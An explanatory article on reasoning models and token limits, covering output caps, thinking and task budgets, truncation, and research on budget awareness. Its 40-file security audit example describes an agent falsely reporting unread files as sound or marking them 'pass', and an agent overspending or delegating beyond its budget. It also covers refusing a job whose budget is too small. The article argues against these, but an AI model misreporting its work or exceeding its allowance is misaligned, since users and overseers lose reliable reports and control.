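# How reasoning models should behave when they are about to exhaust their token budget

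## What happens when a reasoning model reaches its token limit?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before it gives its final answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) describes this chain of thought, or reasoning trace, as an intermediate response that works through a task step by step, and cautions against taking "reasoning" too literally. OpenAI popularised the design in 2024 with o1, and the other large AI companies now sell models of the same kind. Like any language model, a reasoning model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It writes the trace and then the answer one token at a time, and every token it writes counts against some limit.

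Much of what the model writes never reaches the reader. OpenAI hides the trace from developers who use its models through its API (the interface that lets other programs call a model), and says the trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returns a summary of the trace or nothing. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning. Both companies bill the hidden tokens as output, and Google charges for all of its Gemini models' thinking, though developers get at most a summary. In the Claude chat application, thinking counts toward the user's usage limit, which Anthropic measures in tokens.

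Developers accept the expense because longer reasoning usually makes answers more accurate. With more room, a model can try a second approach, check a calculation, or notice a mistake and go back. But returns diminish on some tasks, according to *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude on AWS. Anthropic's *Effort* says that Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain by the third of five effort levels, and that the top level is slower and more expensive than the fourth, often for a small improvement. Longer reasoning can also delay the answer, because the user may have to wait for the whole trace to finish before seeing the first word.

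### The different limits

"Token limit" can mean several things, and they differ in whether they actually stop the model and in whether the model knows about them.

| Limit | What it covers | Who sets it | Enforced or advisory | Can the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | One response, trace and answer together | The developer, up to the model's maximum | Enforced | Normally not |
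| Thinking budget | The reasoning trace alone | The developer | Advisory in the main commercial versions, strict in some research | Varies |
| Context window | All the text, input and output, that the model can take into account at once | The model's maker | Enforced | Only if the system supplies a count |
| Task budget | A whole job, across many responses and tool calls | The developer | Advisory | Yes, as a countdown |
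| Step, cost or time limit | An agent's run | The developer | Enforced by the surrounding software | Normally not |

The output cap is the limit that most often cuts text off. The developer sets it in each request, and software outside the model counts tokens and stops generation at the cap. Stopping before the response is finished is called truncation. The reasoning trace counts towards the cap, so a cap that suits a model answering directly is often too small for one that reasons first. OpenAI advises developers new to reasoning models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The cap is not part of the text the model reads, so the model normally has no access to the number unless the developer also states it in the prompt.

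A thinking budget should solve this by reserving tokens for the answer, but commercial budgets have been approximate. Google lets developers set a budget of 128 to 32,768 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but warns that the model may overshoot or undershoot it. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the figure a soft limit, and AWS calls the equivalent for older Claude models a target. Google now recommends named levels of thinking instead for Gemini 3 onward, and Claude models from version 4.7 reject any request that contains a fixed thinking budget, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. Researchers still enforce strict budgets by ending the trace from outside, a technique known as budget forcing.

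The context window matters most for agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or a code runner and reading the results, until it ends the job. Instructions, earlier messages and tool results all accumulate in the window, and a single large file can take thousands of tokens. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the usual remedy, which is called compaction. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces older history with a summary and the agent carries on. The summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the job.

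A task budget is a softer limit than an output cap. In Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer sets an allowance of at least 20,000 tokens for the whole job, and the model receives a running countdown. Unlike an output cap, the allowance covers what the agent reads from its tools as well as what it writes. In Anthropic's example, an agent with 100,000 tokens audits code over three requests, writes 15,000 tokens, reads 4,000 tokens of tool output and finishes with 81,000 left. The agent is not forced to stop when the allowance runs out. It may overrun if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing, and Anthropic tells developers who need a firm limit to set an output cap as well. That cap applies separately to each request, so it does not limit the total tokens used for the job.

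Developers can set limits on a model's work through the harness, the software that runs the model's tools, counts its tokens and stops it. Anthropic's harness can cap the number of rounds of tool use or the dollars an agent spends, but sets neither cap by default. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, offers a cost limit and a time limit that counts only the time its agents spend working.

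### Effort settings

An effort setting changes how much a model tends to think but doesn't set a cap. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", although not every model accepts every level, and Anthropic's run from "low" to "max". Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic includes the effort value in the model's prompt, and it affects the number and length of Claude's tool calls as well as its thinking.

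A model is more likely to reach its output cap at high effort. Anthropic suggests that developers raise the cap if the truncated responses needed all that reasoning, or lower the effort if the model was overthinking.

At low effort, a model can also leave work unfinished without reaching its token limit. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, is more likely at the lowest effort level to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when it works from a long agent prompt. Because the model ended the response itself, there is no reason for the software to mark it as incomplete.

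### What the user or the program receives

The most obvious result of hitting an enforced token cap is text that breaks off, possibly mid-sentence. An agent may instead leave a tool call with its end missing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to resend the request with a higher cap in that case, because the incomplete call is unusable.

The answer can also be empty. OpenAI warns that the model may reach the cap before it has written any visible text, in which case the developer still pays for the input and the reasoning. This happens when the reasoning trace is long enough to use up the output cap, though developers who see it for the first time tend to suspect a bug. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O1-mini model output '' with finish_reason of length*, includes a usage record in which a now outdated model spent its entire cap of 4,000 tokens on reasoning and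 returned an empty answer. A later post there, *Responses API* (2026), reports the same result from newer models. On Google's forum, the developer who started *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS* asked whether it was a bug.

A program can distinguish a truncated response from a finished one by its status code, a short field returned with the text. OpenAI's current interface marks a truncated response "incomplete" and gives the output cap as the reason. Anthropic's interface returns a stop reason, which is "end_turn" if Claude finished naturally, "max_tokens" if it hit the output cap, and a separate value if the context window filled up. Anthropic counts a truncated response as a successful request, so a program that checks only for errors will present a partial answer as complete. If the text is streamed to the screen as the model writes it, the code arrives at the end, when the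 user may already have read the response. Anthropic therefore advises developers to have their software append a notice that the response is incomplete. Without that step, the user may get no notice, and a break at the end of a paragraph is hard to spot.

Limits on whole runs can similarly leave the user without an answer. When Anthropic's harness stops an agent for taking too many steps or spending too much, it returns an error code and no final text. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for a related Anthropic service, Avilla (2026) asked a research agent for a report on a software market and set a deliberately low spending cap of ten cents. The agent made 11 tool calls, nearly all web searches, and had not written a message when the cap took effect. (The bill came to 12 cents because the service lets the current request finish before it enforces the cap.) This service pauses the job and keeps its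 files and conversation, so once Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, the agent resumed and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. But anyone who looked at the paused job had to read the event log to find out how far it had got.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer sets an output cap of 32,000 tokens and asks a model to find the error in an engineering calculation. The model reasons for 31,500 tokens. Its answer needs 1,200 tokens but only 500 remain, so the software stops it with about 42% of the answer written. The developer pays for 32,000 output tokens and receives 500 tokens of readable text, with a status code that marks the response as incomplete.

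How useful those 500 tokens are depends on what the model put first. If the answer opens with the faulty line and its correction, the reader gets the main result without the explanation and caveats. An answer that opens with the method is cut off before it reaches the result. If the trace had been 500 tokens longer, there would have been no room for an answer. If it had been 700 tokens shorter, about 2% of its length, the answer would have been complete. Those 700 tokens were perhaps one last re-check of a result the model already had.

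A thinking budget of 30,000 tokens would have left 2,000 for the answer, if the model had stayed within it. A lower effort setting would probably have shortened the trace, but the developer couldn't have predicted by how much. The developer could also raise the cap to 40,000 and try again. That would probably work, but the second run might not follow the same path as the first, and the developer would pay for both.

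The model could have done better only by luck, because it did not know about the cap. A cap stops generation without any change in the text beforehand, and the model gets no further turn in which to add a note. If the model had learned at 30,000 tokens that 2,000 were left, it could have stopped the re-check and written the full answer. It could also have given the result in 200 tokens and said that the check was unfinished, or presented the unchecked result as checked.

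OpenAI suggests a very small version of such a warning in its advice on response length. Its prompt allows the model 100 tokens and asks it to write "Need more room" if that is too few. Even those three words use tokens, so a warning has to come while the model still has room to act on it. A model stopped without warning can't choose how to use its last tokens or report what it left undone.

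## What would good behaviour under a token limit look like?

A model that learns of its limit early enough can pace its work, reserve tokens for the answer, deliver the most valuable part first, list what is missing and identify the next step. These five habits are a reasonable standard for judging models that run short of tokens. A client would expect the same of a surveyor with one day to inspect a very large house.

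### What the user needs

Pacing matters because a model whose budget is too small for the whole job has to leave something out, and without a plan it does so by accident. If an agent checks files in alphabetical order until its tokens run out, the files it never opens are simply the ones that come last in the alphabet. A plan can also show early on that the job won't fit, while the user can still change the job. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a feature of this kind in GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026, which can set out a plan of its thinking at the start so that the user can correct its course while it works.

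The model has to keep room for the answer because the user usually can't read anything else. In the engineering example above, the last 700 tokens of reasoning took up room that the answer needed. The model should also keep room for caveats, since they tend to come at the end of the answer, where a cap would cut them off.

Putting the most valuable part first protects the user when the model has reserved too few tokens for its reply, and it also suits readers who stop early. Older models had a good reason to put the answer later, because they had no separate trace and did their working in the reply itself. If they opened with the result of a hard calculation, it was close to a guess. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it once advised models to show their work before stating such an answer. A reasoning model has already done the work in its trace, so it can open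 with the result.

The model should say what is missing because the user can't otherwise tell an unchecked part from one that passed. If an audit lists no problems for a file, the file may be clean or the auditor may never have opened it. The user would release the software in the first case and find another reviewer in the second. The model may also be missing part of its input. ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledges, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

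An unfinished job also leaves the user to decide whether to pay for more work, do the rest by hand, or accept what there is. To decide, the user needs to know what remains and roughly how many tokens it would take. An offer to check 15 named files using about 290,000 tokens is therefore much more useful than a vague offer of more help. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted one of its models to write fewer teaser-style endings such as "If you want…".

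### What developers have published

OpenAI has written about length limits since the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The draft gives reasons for both long and short responses. A model should be thorough, take on laborious tasks without complaint, and prefer something immediately usable, such as a complete email, to a fragment that the user has to finish. But it should also avoid responses that a token limit would cut off, and padding, which wastes the user's time and the developer's money. OpenAI added that the model sometimes needs to know its output cap, and promised to tell it whenever a developer had changed the cap from the default.

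The October 2025 edition keeps all of this almost word for word. OpenAI added a warning against excessive hedging, disclaimers and repeated apologies. It also classed the section as a guideline, the weakest of its five levels of authority, so context alone can override it. The list of message settings no longer includes "interactive", a related switch that OpenAI was building in 2024 for developers to turn off when a program rather than a person would read the output.

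The 2025 edition also has a worked example in which a developer sets a cap of 1,024 tokens and a user asks the model to rename the variables throughout a Python file longer than that. In the response OpenAI approves, the model explains that it can't output the whole file at once, delivers the first part, and tells the user to type "continue" for the next. OpenAI marks three alternatives as violations: running out of tokens mid-message, refusing the task, and giving an abridged version for the user to fill in.

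The abridged version counts as a violation even though the model admits to abbreviating. That seems right for code, because a Python file with gaps doesn't run, whereas the first part of a properly converted file is complete up to where it stops. But the same rule doesn't necessarily apply to every task. Someone who wants a summary of a long book is probably better off with a brief summary of the whole book than a detailed one of the first third.

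The model shows three of the five habits in this example: it leaves itself room to finish the message, says what is missing and names the next step. Pacing and ordering matter little here, because a file has a fixed order and the model can see at the outset that the output is too long. A reasoning model often faces a harder task because it doesn't know how long its trace will be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples in the latest edition have such obvious answers that they give little guidance on difficult cases.

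That edition dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The length default was one of the style guidelines, so it may have been retired too, though the new values would still support most of what it said. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does and is uncertain about, and that care includes doing work people can rely on. In August, OpenAI had already added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

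Anthropic also addresses this, but with more general principles. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude can often help with part of a task when it won't do the whole. Claude should be open about what it declines to do, and Anthropic considers it dishonest to pass off a watered-down result as the real thing. That passage is about tasks Claude chooses not to do in full, and a model that runs out of tokens hasn't chosen to do less. But the user is misled in the same way if the model presents the weaker work as complete. The constitution also says that a conscientious professional is honest about what they did and didn't do and how confident they are in their conclusions. For long tasks that hit an obstacle, Anthropic warns Claude against motivated reasoning that would let it finish some version of the job, and says that Claude may simply report that it sees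 no way to do the task as specified.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but the two companies ask for much the same behaviour on unfinished work. Neither company's document shows how models actually behave. OpenAI calls its Spec partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of its current models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test scenarios OpenAI has released to measure the difference between its models' behaviour and the Spec.

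### When is more thinking worth its cost?

The developers' rules cover what a model should deliver, but they don't settle when it should stop thinking. The computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy worked on that question in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), which introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can return an answer whenever it has to stop and gives better answers the longer it runs. Given how quickly each of several such procedures improves its answer, a planner can divide its time among them sensibly.

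A reasoning model doesn't have anytime behaviour by default. Its trace may contain a decent draft answer after 5,000 tokens, but if the model hits the cap before the trace ends, the user gets nothing. The model comes closer to anytime behaviour if it settles on a provisional answer early and spends later tokens improving it, provided that it or the software around it can deliver that answer at short notice.

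Knowing the budget in advance also helps. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein studied contract algorithms, which need to know their time allowance at the start and may return nothing useful if stopped sooner. If the deadline is unknown, such an algorithm can run repeatedly, doubling its allowance each time from 1,000 tokens to 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. If the deadline falls just before the fourth run ends, the algorithm has used nearly 15,000 tokens and has only the result of the 4,000-token run. Russell and Zilberstein showed that, with doubling, the algorithm needs at most four times as long to reach an equally good result as it would if it knew the deadline.

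Russell and Eric Wefald asked when a further computation is worth doing at all. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), they treated thinking as an action with a cost, whose benefit is the expected improvement in what the thinker finally does. On this view a check that couldn't change the answer has no value, however thorough it looks. (It may still have value if it changes how confidently the model can state the answer, since the user acts on that as well.)

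With a reserve for the answer added, the rule can take a simple form. Let *b* be the number of tokens left, *r* the number reserved for the answer, and *k* the size of the next block of thinking. *G*(*k*) is the expected gain from that block and *C*(*k*) is its cost. The model should keep thinking as long as there is some *k* for which

*G*(*k*) > *C*(*k*) and *b* − *k* ≥ *r*.

In words, the next block must be worth more than it costs, and it must leave enough tokens to write the answer.

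Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to the user, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the model currently has an 80% chance of being right. Output costs $25 per million tokens, so a block of 1,000 costs 2.5 cents. The model writes 50 tokens a second, so the user also waits 20 seconds for each block, which costs 15 cents if their time is worth $27 an hour. The total cost is 17.5 cents per block.

| Next 1,000 tokens | Chance of being right | Expected gain | Cost | Worth it? |
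|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 80% to 85% | 50 cents | 17.5 cents | Yes |
| Second block | 85% to 88% | 30 cents | 17.5 cents | Yes |
| Third block | 88% to 89% | 10 cents | 17.5 cents | No |

The answer needs 1,200 tokens, and the model adds a margin of 300, so the reserve is 1,500. If the model starts with 5,000 tokens left, it should think for two blocks and then answer, even though it has enough tokens for a third. If it starts with 3,000, it should stop after one block. A second block would still be worth more than it costs, but it would leave only 1,000 tokens for the answer, so the model would be risking an answer with an expected value of $8.50 to gain another 30 cents.

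Looking only one small block ahead can also make a model give up too soon. For example, a second method of solving the problem might take 5,000 tokens and give no information until it is finished, when it raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 95%. The first 1,000 tokens would appear worthless, but the whole attempt would gain $1.50 at a cost of 87.5 cents. Russell and Wefald knew that judging computations one step at a time was an approximation. The rule above avoids the problem by allowing blocks of any size that fits.

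In practice the hard part is estimating *G*(*k*). A model can't directly measure how likely it is to be right or how much another check would help, and estimating these uses tokens too. Users also differ in how much they mind waiting. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time in ChatGPT in early 2026 because it saw that users preferred faster responses, but it still offers longer settings for people who want more depth. So the rule works better as a guide to judgement than as a calculation for the model to do after every paragraph. The reserve is probably easier to apply, since the likely length of a report is easier to estimate than the chance of finding another mistake.

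### A security audit of 40 files

For example, a user might ask an agent with a task budget of 500,000 tokens for a security audit of 40 files. A careful check takes about 18,000 tokens per file. The agent sets aside 30,000 tokens for a quick survey of the code and 20,000 for the final report, leaving 450,000, enough to check 25 files. A full audit would need 770,000 tokens.

The survey lets the agent choose which 25 files to audit. Suppose the agent estimates from it that ten files, which handle logins and payments, each have a 60% chance of containing a serious flaw. Another 15 each have a 20% chance, and the last 15, mostly display code, each have a 5% chance. That makes 9.75 flawed files on average. If a careful check finds every flaw, auditing the riskiest 25 files would find an average of nine flawed files, or 92% of the total. Auditing 25 files in alphabetical order would find about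 six, assuming the names are unrelated to the risk.

The agent could instead give all 40 files a lighter check at 11,250 tokens each. To do better, the lighter check would have to catch more than 92% of what the careful one catches. That may be realistic for simple flaws, but subtle ones probably need the careful check.

The agent could also overspend or hand the remaining files to other agents outside the budget, but that isn't its decision to make. Since September 2025, OpenAI has compared an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, which includes costs. The October 2026 Spec also says models should not use delegation to get around restrictions, as Mowshowitz notes.

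Once the agent has audited 25 files, the value of that work depends on its last message. If it plans badly, it starts on a 26th file and uses up the tokens it had reserved for that message, so the report breaks off mid-sentence. If it listed its findings in the order it read the files, the user might see results for 12 files and not know whether the audit or only the report stopped there. The user can still use those findings, and can tell from the broken sentence that something went wrong.

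A confident full report is worse, even though it looks much better. It lists nine flawed files and states that the rest of the code is sound. This is a false completion claim, a statement that work is finished or checked when it is not. If each of the 15 unread files independently has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 54% chance that at least one has such a flaw. The user would probably release the software without checking the code again. In its 2024 draft, OpenAI ranked a confident wrong answer below every other outcome, including no answer.

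If the agent refuses, saying only that the code is too large to audit within the budget, it is being honest but wastes nearly everything the user has paid for. Refusing makes more sense before the agent has used the tokens, and only if a partial audit would be useless, as it might be for a certificate that has to cover every file. Even then, the agent should say that the full audit needs about 770,000 tokens.

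A labelled partial report could open like this:

> I audited 25 of the 40 files and found serious flaws in nine. I recommend fixing the login bypass in the session code first, because anyone can use it without a password. I confirmed six of the flaws by running tests, but I identified the other three only by reading the code. I did not check the 15 files listed at the end. They looked lower-risk in a quick survey, but I can't rule out flaws in them, or flaws that depend on how they interact with the files I read. Checking them would take about 290,000 more tokens.

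The user can start on the login bypass at once and decide later about the rest. The passage takes perhaps 150 of the 20,000 tokens reserved for the report, so disclosing the gap uses very little of the budget. The bigger drawback is that the agent looks less successful, since a reader comparing two reports might prefer the one that seems complete. That is a reason to train and grade models carefully, because a grader who can't see which files the agent opened may reward the wrong report.

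### When the norms conflict

Some of the conflicts are mild. OpenAI's warning against disclaimers barely conflicts with the caveats in the partial report, because its examples are empty remarks, such as a reminder that the model is an AI, while a list of unread files is specific information the user can use. The preference for immediately usable work can be harder to satisfy under a limit. An agent that has rewritten half of a program may leave it unable to run, and might do better to finish one small feature than to start on all of them.

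A harder conflict arises when no person reads the output. Suppose the audit feeds a program that approves or blocks software releases. The developer has asked for strict JSON, a structured text format, with one entry per file and a status of either "pass" or "fail". Neither status fits a file that the agent didn't open, and the program couldn't parse the output if the agent added an explanation outside the JSON.

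OpenAI's 2024 draft Model Spec favoured keeping to the requested format over adding a caveat. With the "interactive" setting off, the model was to output exactly what the developer had asked for and nothing else. Developers have good reasons to want that, because one stray sentence can break software that depends on the output. A caveat also might not reach anyone. The model can't tell whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, as OpenAI points out, or what that person would see.

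But an instruction about format doesn't give the model permission to make a false entry. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and a request for JSON specifies only the output's format. Marking the 15 unread files "pass" would be a false claim that the agent had checked them, and the program would act on it without the doubts a person might have. "Fail" is safer because it blocks the release, but it is untrue and would send someone looking for flaws that the agent never found. The agent could leave the files out, but that works only if the program treats a missing entry as unchecked.

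If every permitted output would be misleading, the agent should break the format or return an error, so that the program fails visibly and the developer can investigate. OpenAI's general rule in the 2025 edition supports this: a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it has no way to proceed. Truncation is less dangerous here than in prose because it also causes a visible failure. Truncated JSON lacks its closing brackets, so a standard parser rejects it, whereas the parser would accept a false "pass".

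The developer can prevent the problem by adding a third status, "not checked", before the run. This would use a few tokens per file and let the agent report unchecked files in a form the program can act on.

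## How does a model know how many tokens it has left?

The agent in the audit example could plan because it knew its budget and how much of it remained. A language model has no built-in counter that gives it either figure. It chooses each token based on the preceding text, which doesn't normally include its own length or the cap. Unless someone supplies the figures, the model has to guess its usage from what it has written.

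Models are bad at estimating the length of a text once it is more than a few sentences long. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had three small open models summarise government reports in 100 to 400 tokens, then gave each model its own summaries back and asked how long they were. The estimates became less accurate as the summaries grew longer. *TASE* (2025), a test of how well models handle individual tokens, shows the same decline in nearly every model, except OpenAI's o3. A reasoning trace may be a hundred times as long as a 400-token summary. A model could count its tokens one by one in the trace, but the count would use at least as many tokens as the text it was counting.

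Models carry some rough internal information about how much they have left to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a number from a model's internal activity, to predict how many more tokens the model would write. On school maths problems, the probe's average error for one small Llama model was 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the same number. In another small model, the estimate jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second look at the problem. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar signal in reasoning traces, though it is weaker in longer ones.

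This signal can't replace a counter, because it reflects how much the model is going to write, which is unrelated to how much it is allowed to write. Merzouk and colleagues also excluded every response that hit the length limit, so their results don't cover the cases that matter most here. And a probe can detect information that the model can't report or use in planning.

### Stating the budget in the prompt

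The simplest remedy is to tell the model its budget at the start. In an early study, *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a word problem to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With no budget, the model used 258 tokens. When asked to use fewer than 50, it used 86 and still got the right answer, but when asked to use fewer than 10, its usage rose to 157.

Han and colleagues found that as they lowered the stated budget, the model's token usage fell at first and then rose again, a pattern they call "token elasticity". They attribute the rise to the model abandoning a limit it can't meet and returning to long reasoning. A developer who sets the budget too low can therefore get a longer answer than a somewhat higher budget would produce.

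They therefore built a method that first asks the model how many tokens a question needs and then puts that number in the prompt. Across six sets of maths problems, average output fell from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. On college-level problems, accuracy fell further, from 78% to 70%. On the same problems, o3-mini, an early reasoning model, cut its output from 1,164 tokens to 678 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

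A stated budget can therefore make reasoning shorter, but the model doesn't treat the number as a limit. The number also stays the same as the model writes. If the prompt allows 8,000 tokens and the model has written 5,000, it has to work out how many remain from its own poor estimate of how many it has used.

### Keeping a running count in the text

A model doesn't need to estimate how many tokens it has used if it is given a running count. Xiao and colleagues had software pause the model at the end of each sentence, insert the number of tokens used so far, and let the model continue. When Qwen3-8B, one of the three models tested, wrote summaries to a target length, its average error fell from 52 tokens to 23. The share of summaries within 10 tokens of the target rose from 15% to 58%.

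The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much less. It hit the target more often, but its average miss rose slightly, so a model also needs some skill to use the count. On general questions, models sometimes reached the target length but gave worse answers, until Xiao and colleagues trained them with the counts in place. Token budgets carry a similar risk, because a model that treats its budget as a target rather than an upper limit would pad easy answers.

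ByteDance trained its open Seed-OSS models to track their own token use. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025) gives an example with a thinking budget of 512 tokens. The model interrupts its reasoning to write that it has used 129 tokens and has 383 left. It adds similar notes at 258 and 393 tokens, then writes that its budget is exhausted and that it will now answer. In a sample output in vLLM's guide to running the model, *Seed OSS 36B*, such a note appears after 260 tokens, in the middle of a calculation about eggs, and the reasoning resumes in the next sentence.

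ByteDance describes these figures as estimates, which the model learned to make in training. The company recommends budgets in multiples of 512 because it trained the model extensively on those. For anything below 512, it recommends a budget of zero, which makes the model answer directly. The notes also use up some of the budget. If each takes about 20 tokens, the four in the example would use 80, or about 16% of the total, though that share would be much smaller if a larger budget had notes further apart. BudgetThinker, a training method from 2025, similarly uses special tokens to indicate how much of the model's budget remains.

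In two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic added a feature it called context awareness. The system tells the model at the start how many tokens its context window holds, and after each tool call it reports how many the model has used and how many are left (for example, 35,000 used and 165,000 left out of 200,000). An early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* compares a model without this information to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock. Anthropic trained both models to keep working until the end of the window, so that they wouldn't guess how much was left and stop early.

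The notices arrive only after tool calls, so a model that reasons for 30,000 tokens between calls gets no update. They also cover only the context window, which may be nearly empty when a response reaches its output cap. No later Claude model receives them, and Sonnet 4.5 has been retired from Anthropic's own platforms. For newer models, the current version of Anthropic's *Context windows* points developers to task budgets.

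### How task budgets count tokens

When Claude has a task budget, Anthropic's servers insert a countdown of the remaining tokens into the text it reads. Everything Claude writes and every tool result it reads lowers the countdown, but text it has already processed does not lower it again.

That exclusion matters for agents because each time a tool returns a result, the developer's software resends the whole conversation with the new result at the end. Anthropic breaks down its 100,000-token example, mentioned earlier, request by request.

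| Request | Tokens sent to Claude | New tokens counted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 20 | 5,000 of thinking and a tool call | About 95,000 |
| 2 | About 7,800 | 2,800 of tool results, 4,000 of thinking and a second tool call | About 88,200 |
| 3 | About 13,000 | 1,200 of tool results, 6,000 for the final report | About 81,000 |

The software sends about 20,800 tokens in total, including the opening message three times and Claude's first reply twice. The budget counts each of these only once, so it falls by 19,000 tokens.

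The difference is small in this example but grows quickly in longer jobs. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests and each adds 5,000 new tokens. The budget would count 250,000 tokens, while the software would resend about 6.1 million tokens of old text. If the budget counted the old text, it would run out early, and an agent that worked in many small steps would use more of the budget than one that did the same work in a few large steps. The drawback of excluding old text is that the countdown doesn't track the bill, because developers also pay for the text they resend.

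A budget covers everything Claude does in response to one user message. If Claude stops and the user replies "Continue", a new budget starts. For now, the countdown also includes earlier history that remains in the conversation, so part of the new budget may appear to be used already. If the developer's software adds an instruction to a tool result, such as a request to check one more file, Claude continues on the old budget. A developer who adds work this way has to raise the budget separately.

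Compaction also causes a problem because it removes text that the server would otherwise count. Anthropic's servers keep track of the tokens already spent when they write the summary themselves, but they have no record of the deleted messages when the developer's own software writes it. The countdown would then restart at the full budget, so the developer has to send a corrected starting figure. In Anthropic's example, the budget is 128,000 tokens and the deleted messages account for 45,000, so the developer tells the server that 83,000 remain.

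The 45,000 must not include the new summary or any message still in the conversation, because the server counts those itself. The developer then sends the same 83,000 with every later request, and the server subtracts new usage. If the developer also lowers the figure each time, that usage counts twice, and Anthropic warns that Claude will then finish earlier than the budget requires.

The countdown only gives Claude information, so the budget is advisory and Claude can overrun it. This is useful when an agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, but it also means the budget works only as well as the model's judgement. For instance, Claude may refuse a job or stop early if the budget is clearly too small.

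Only the model receives the countdown. The response to the developer doesn't include the remaining budget, so a developer who wants to track it has to add up the usage separately. If Claude ends a job early because it is running low on tokens, its final message may be the only place where the user can learn why.

Task budgets are still in beta. All of Anthropic's latest models support them (Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), but Sonnet 5 does not. Task budgets are also unavailable in Cowork and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so many people who use Claude for long jobs can't set one.

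### Counting steps instead of tokens

A harness can give an agent a cruder measure of how much it has left, without help from the model's maker. Ma, Wang and colleagues did this in their September 2026 study, *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* In one of their two harnesses, the agent works only by typing commands and has at most 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes for each task. An agent that leaves no file in the required place fails every test for that task, however much it has learned about the project.

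Ma and colleagues changed the harness so that every command's output also includes the number of commands the agent has used. They say that without this count, agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. They don't give a measured comparison, so we can't tell how much the counter helped. But their agents ran on recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, and Avilla's research agent failed in the same way.

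A step count is easy to add and works with any model. But it is a poor guide to how many tokens are left, because one command may return a single line and another an entire file. An agent with 60 commands left could fill its context window with the next three. If the harness limits both steps and tokens, the agent needs both counts.

### Estimating how much the job still needs

An accurate countdown can show that an agent has 81,000 tokens left, but not whether the rest of the job will take 40,000 or 400,000. The agent needs some estimate of that to decide whether to narrow the job, ask for more tokens or carry on. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well models make this estimate.

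Lin and colleagues first asked models for a single token estimate at the start of each task. The models guessed too low more often than too high, and their later estimates often disagreed with the first. The researchers therefore switched to asking for a range at every step.

Lin and colleagues collect the estimates in two stages. First, an agent does the task with no budget constraint while the software records what it does and how many tokens each step uses. They then go back through the record and, at every step except the last, show the same model the work up to that point and a summary of the tokens used so far, and ask how many more the task will need. The model gives a lower and an upper bound, or reports that it can't finish. The stages are separate because making an estimate also uses tokens, which would otherwise distort the task's token count.

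For runs that succeeded, the score rewards ranges that are both right and narrow. If *R* is the true remaining cost and the model predicts a range from *L* to *U*, the score is

max(0, 1 − (*U* − *L*)/*R*) if *R* lies between *L* and *U*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a task needs 10,000 more tokens. A range of 9,000 to 12,000 would score 0.7. A range of 8,000 to 9,500 would score zero because it excludes 10,000, and a range of 5,000 to 15,000 would score zero because it is too wide to be of much use. A model that wrongly declares the task impossible also scores zero.

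Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets
- Search-R1, a set of questions that require several searches
- SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub
- Warehouse, a simulation in which the agent manages stock for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and storage space

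Each combination of model and environment produced 2,000 to 3,000 estimates.

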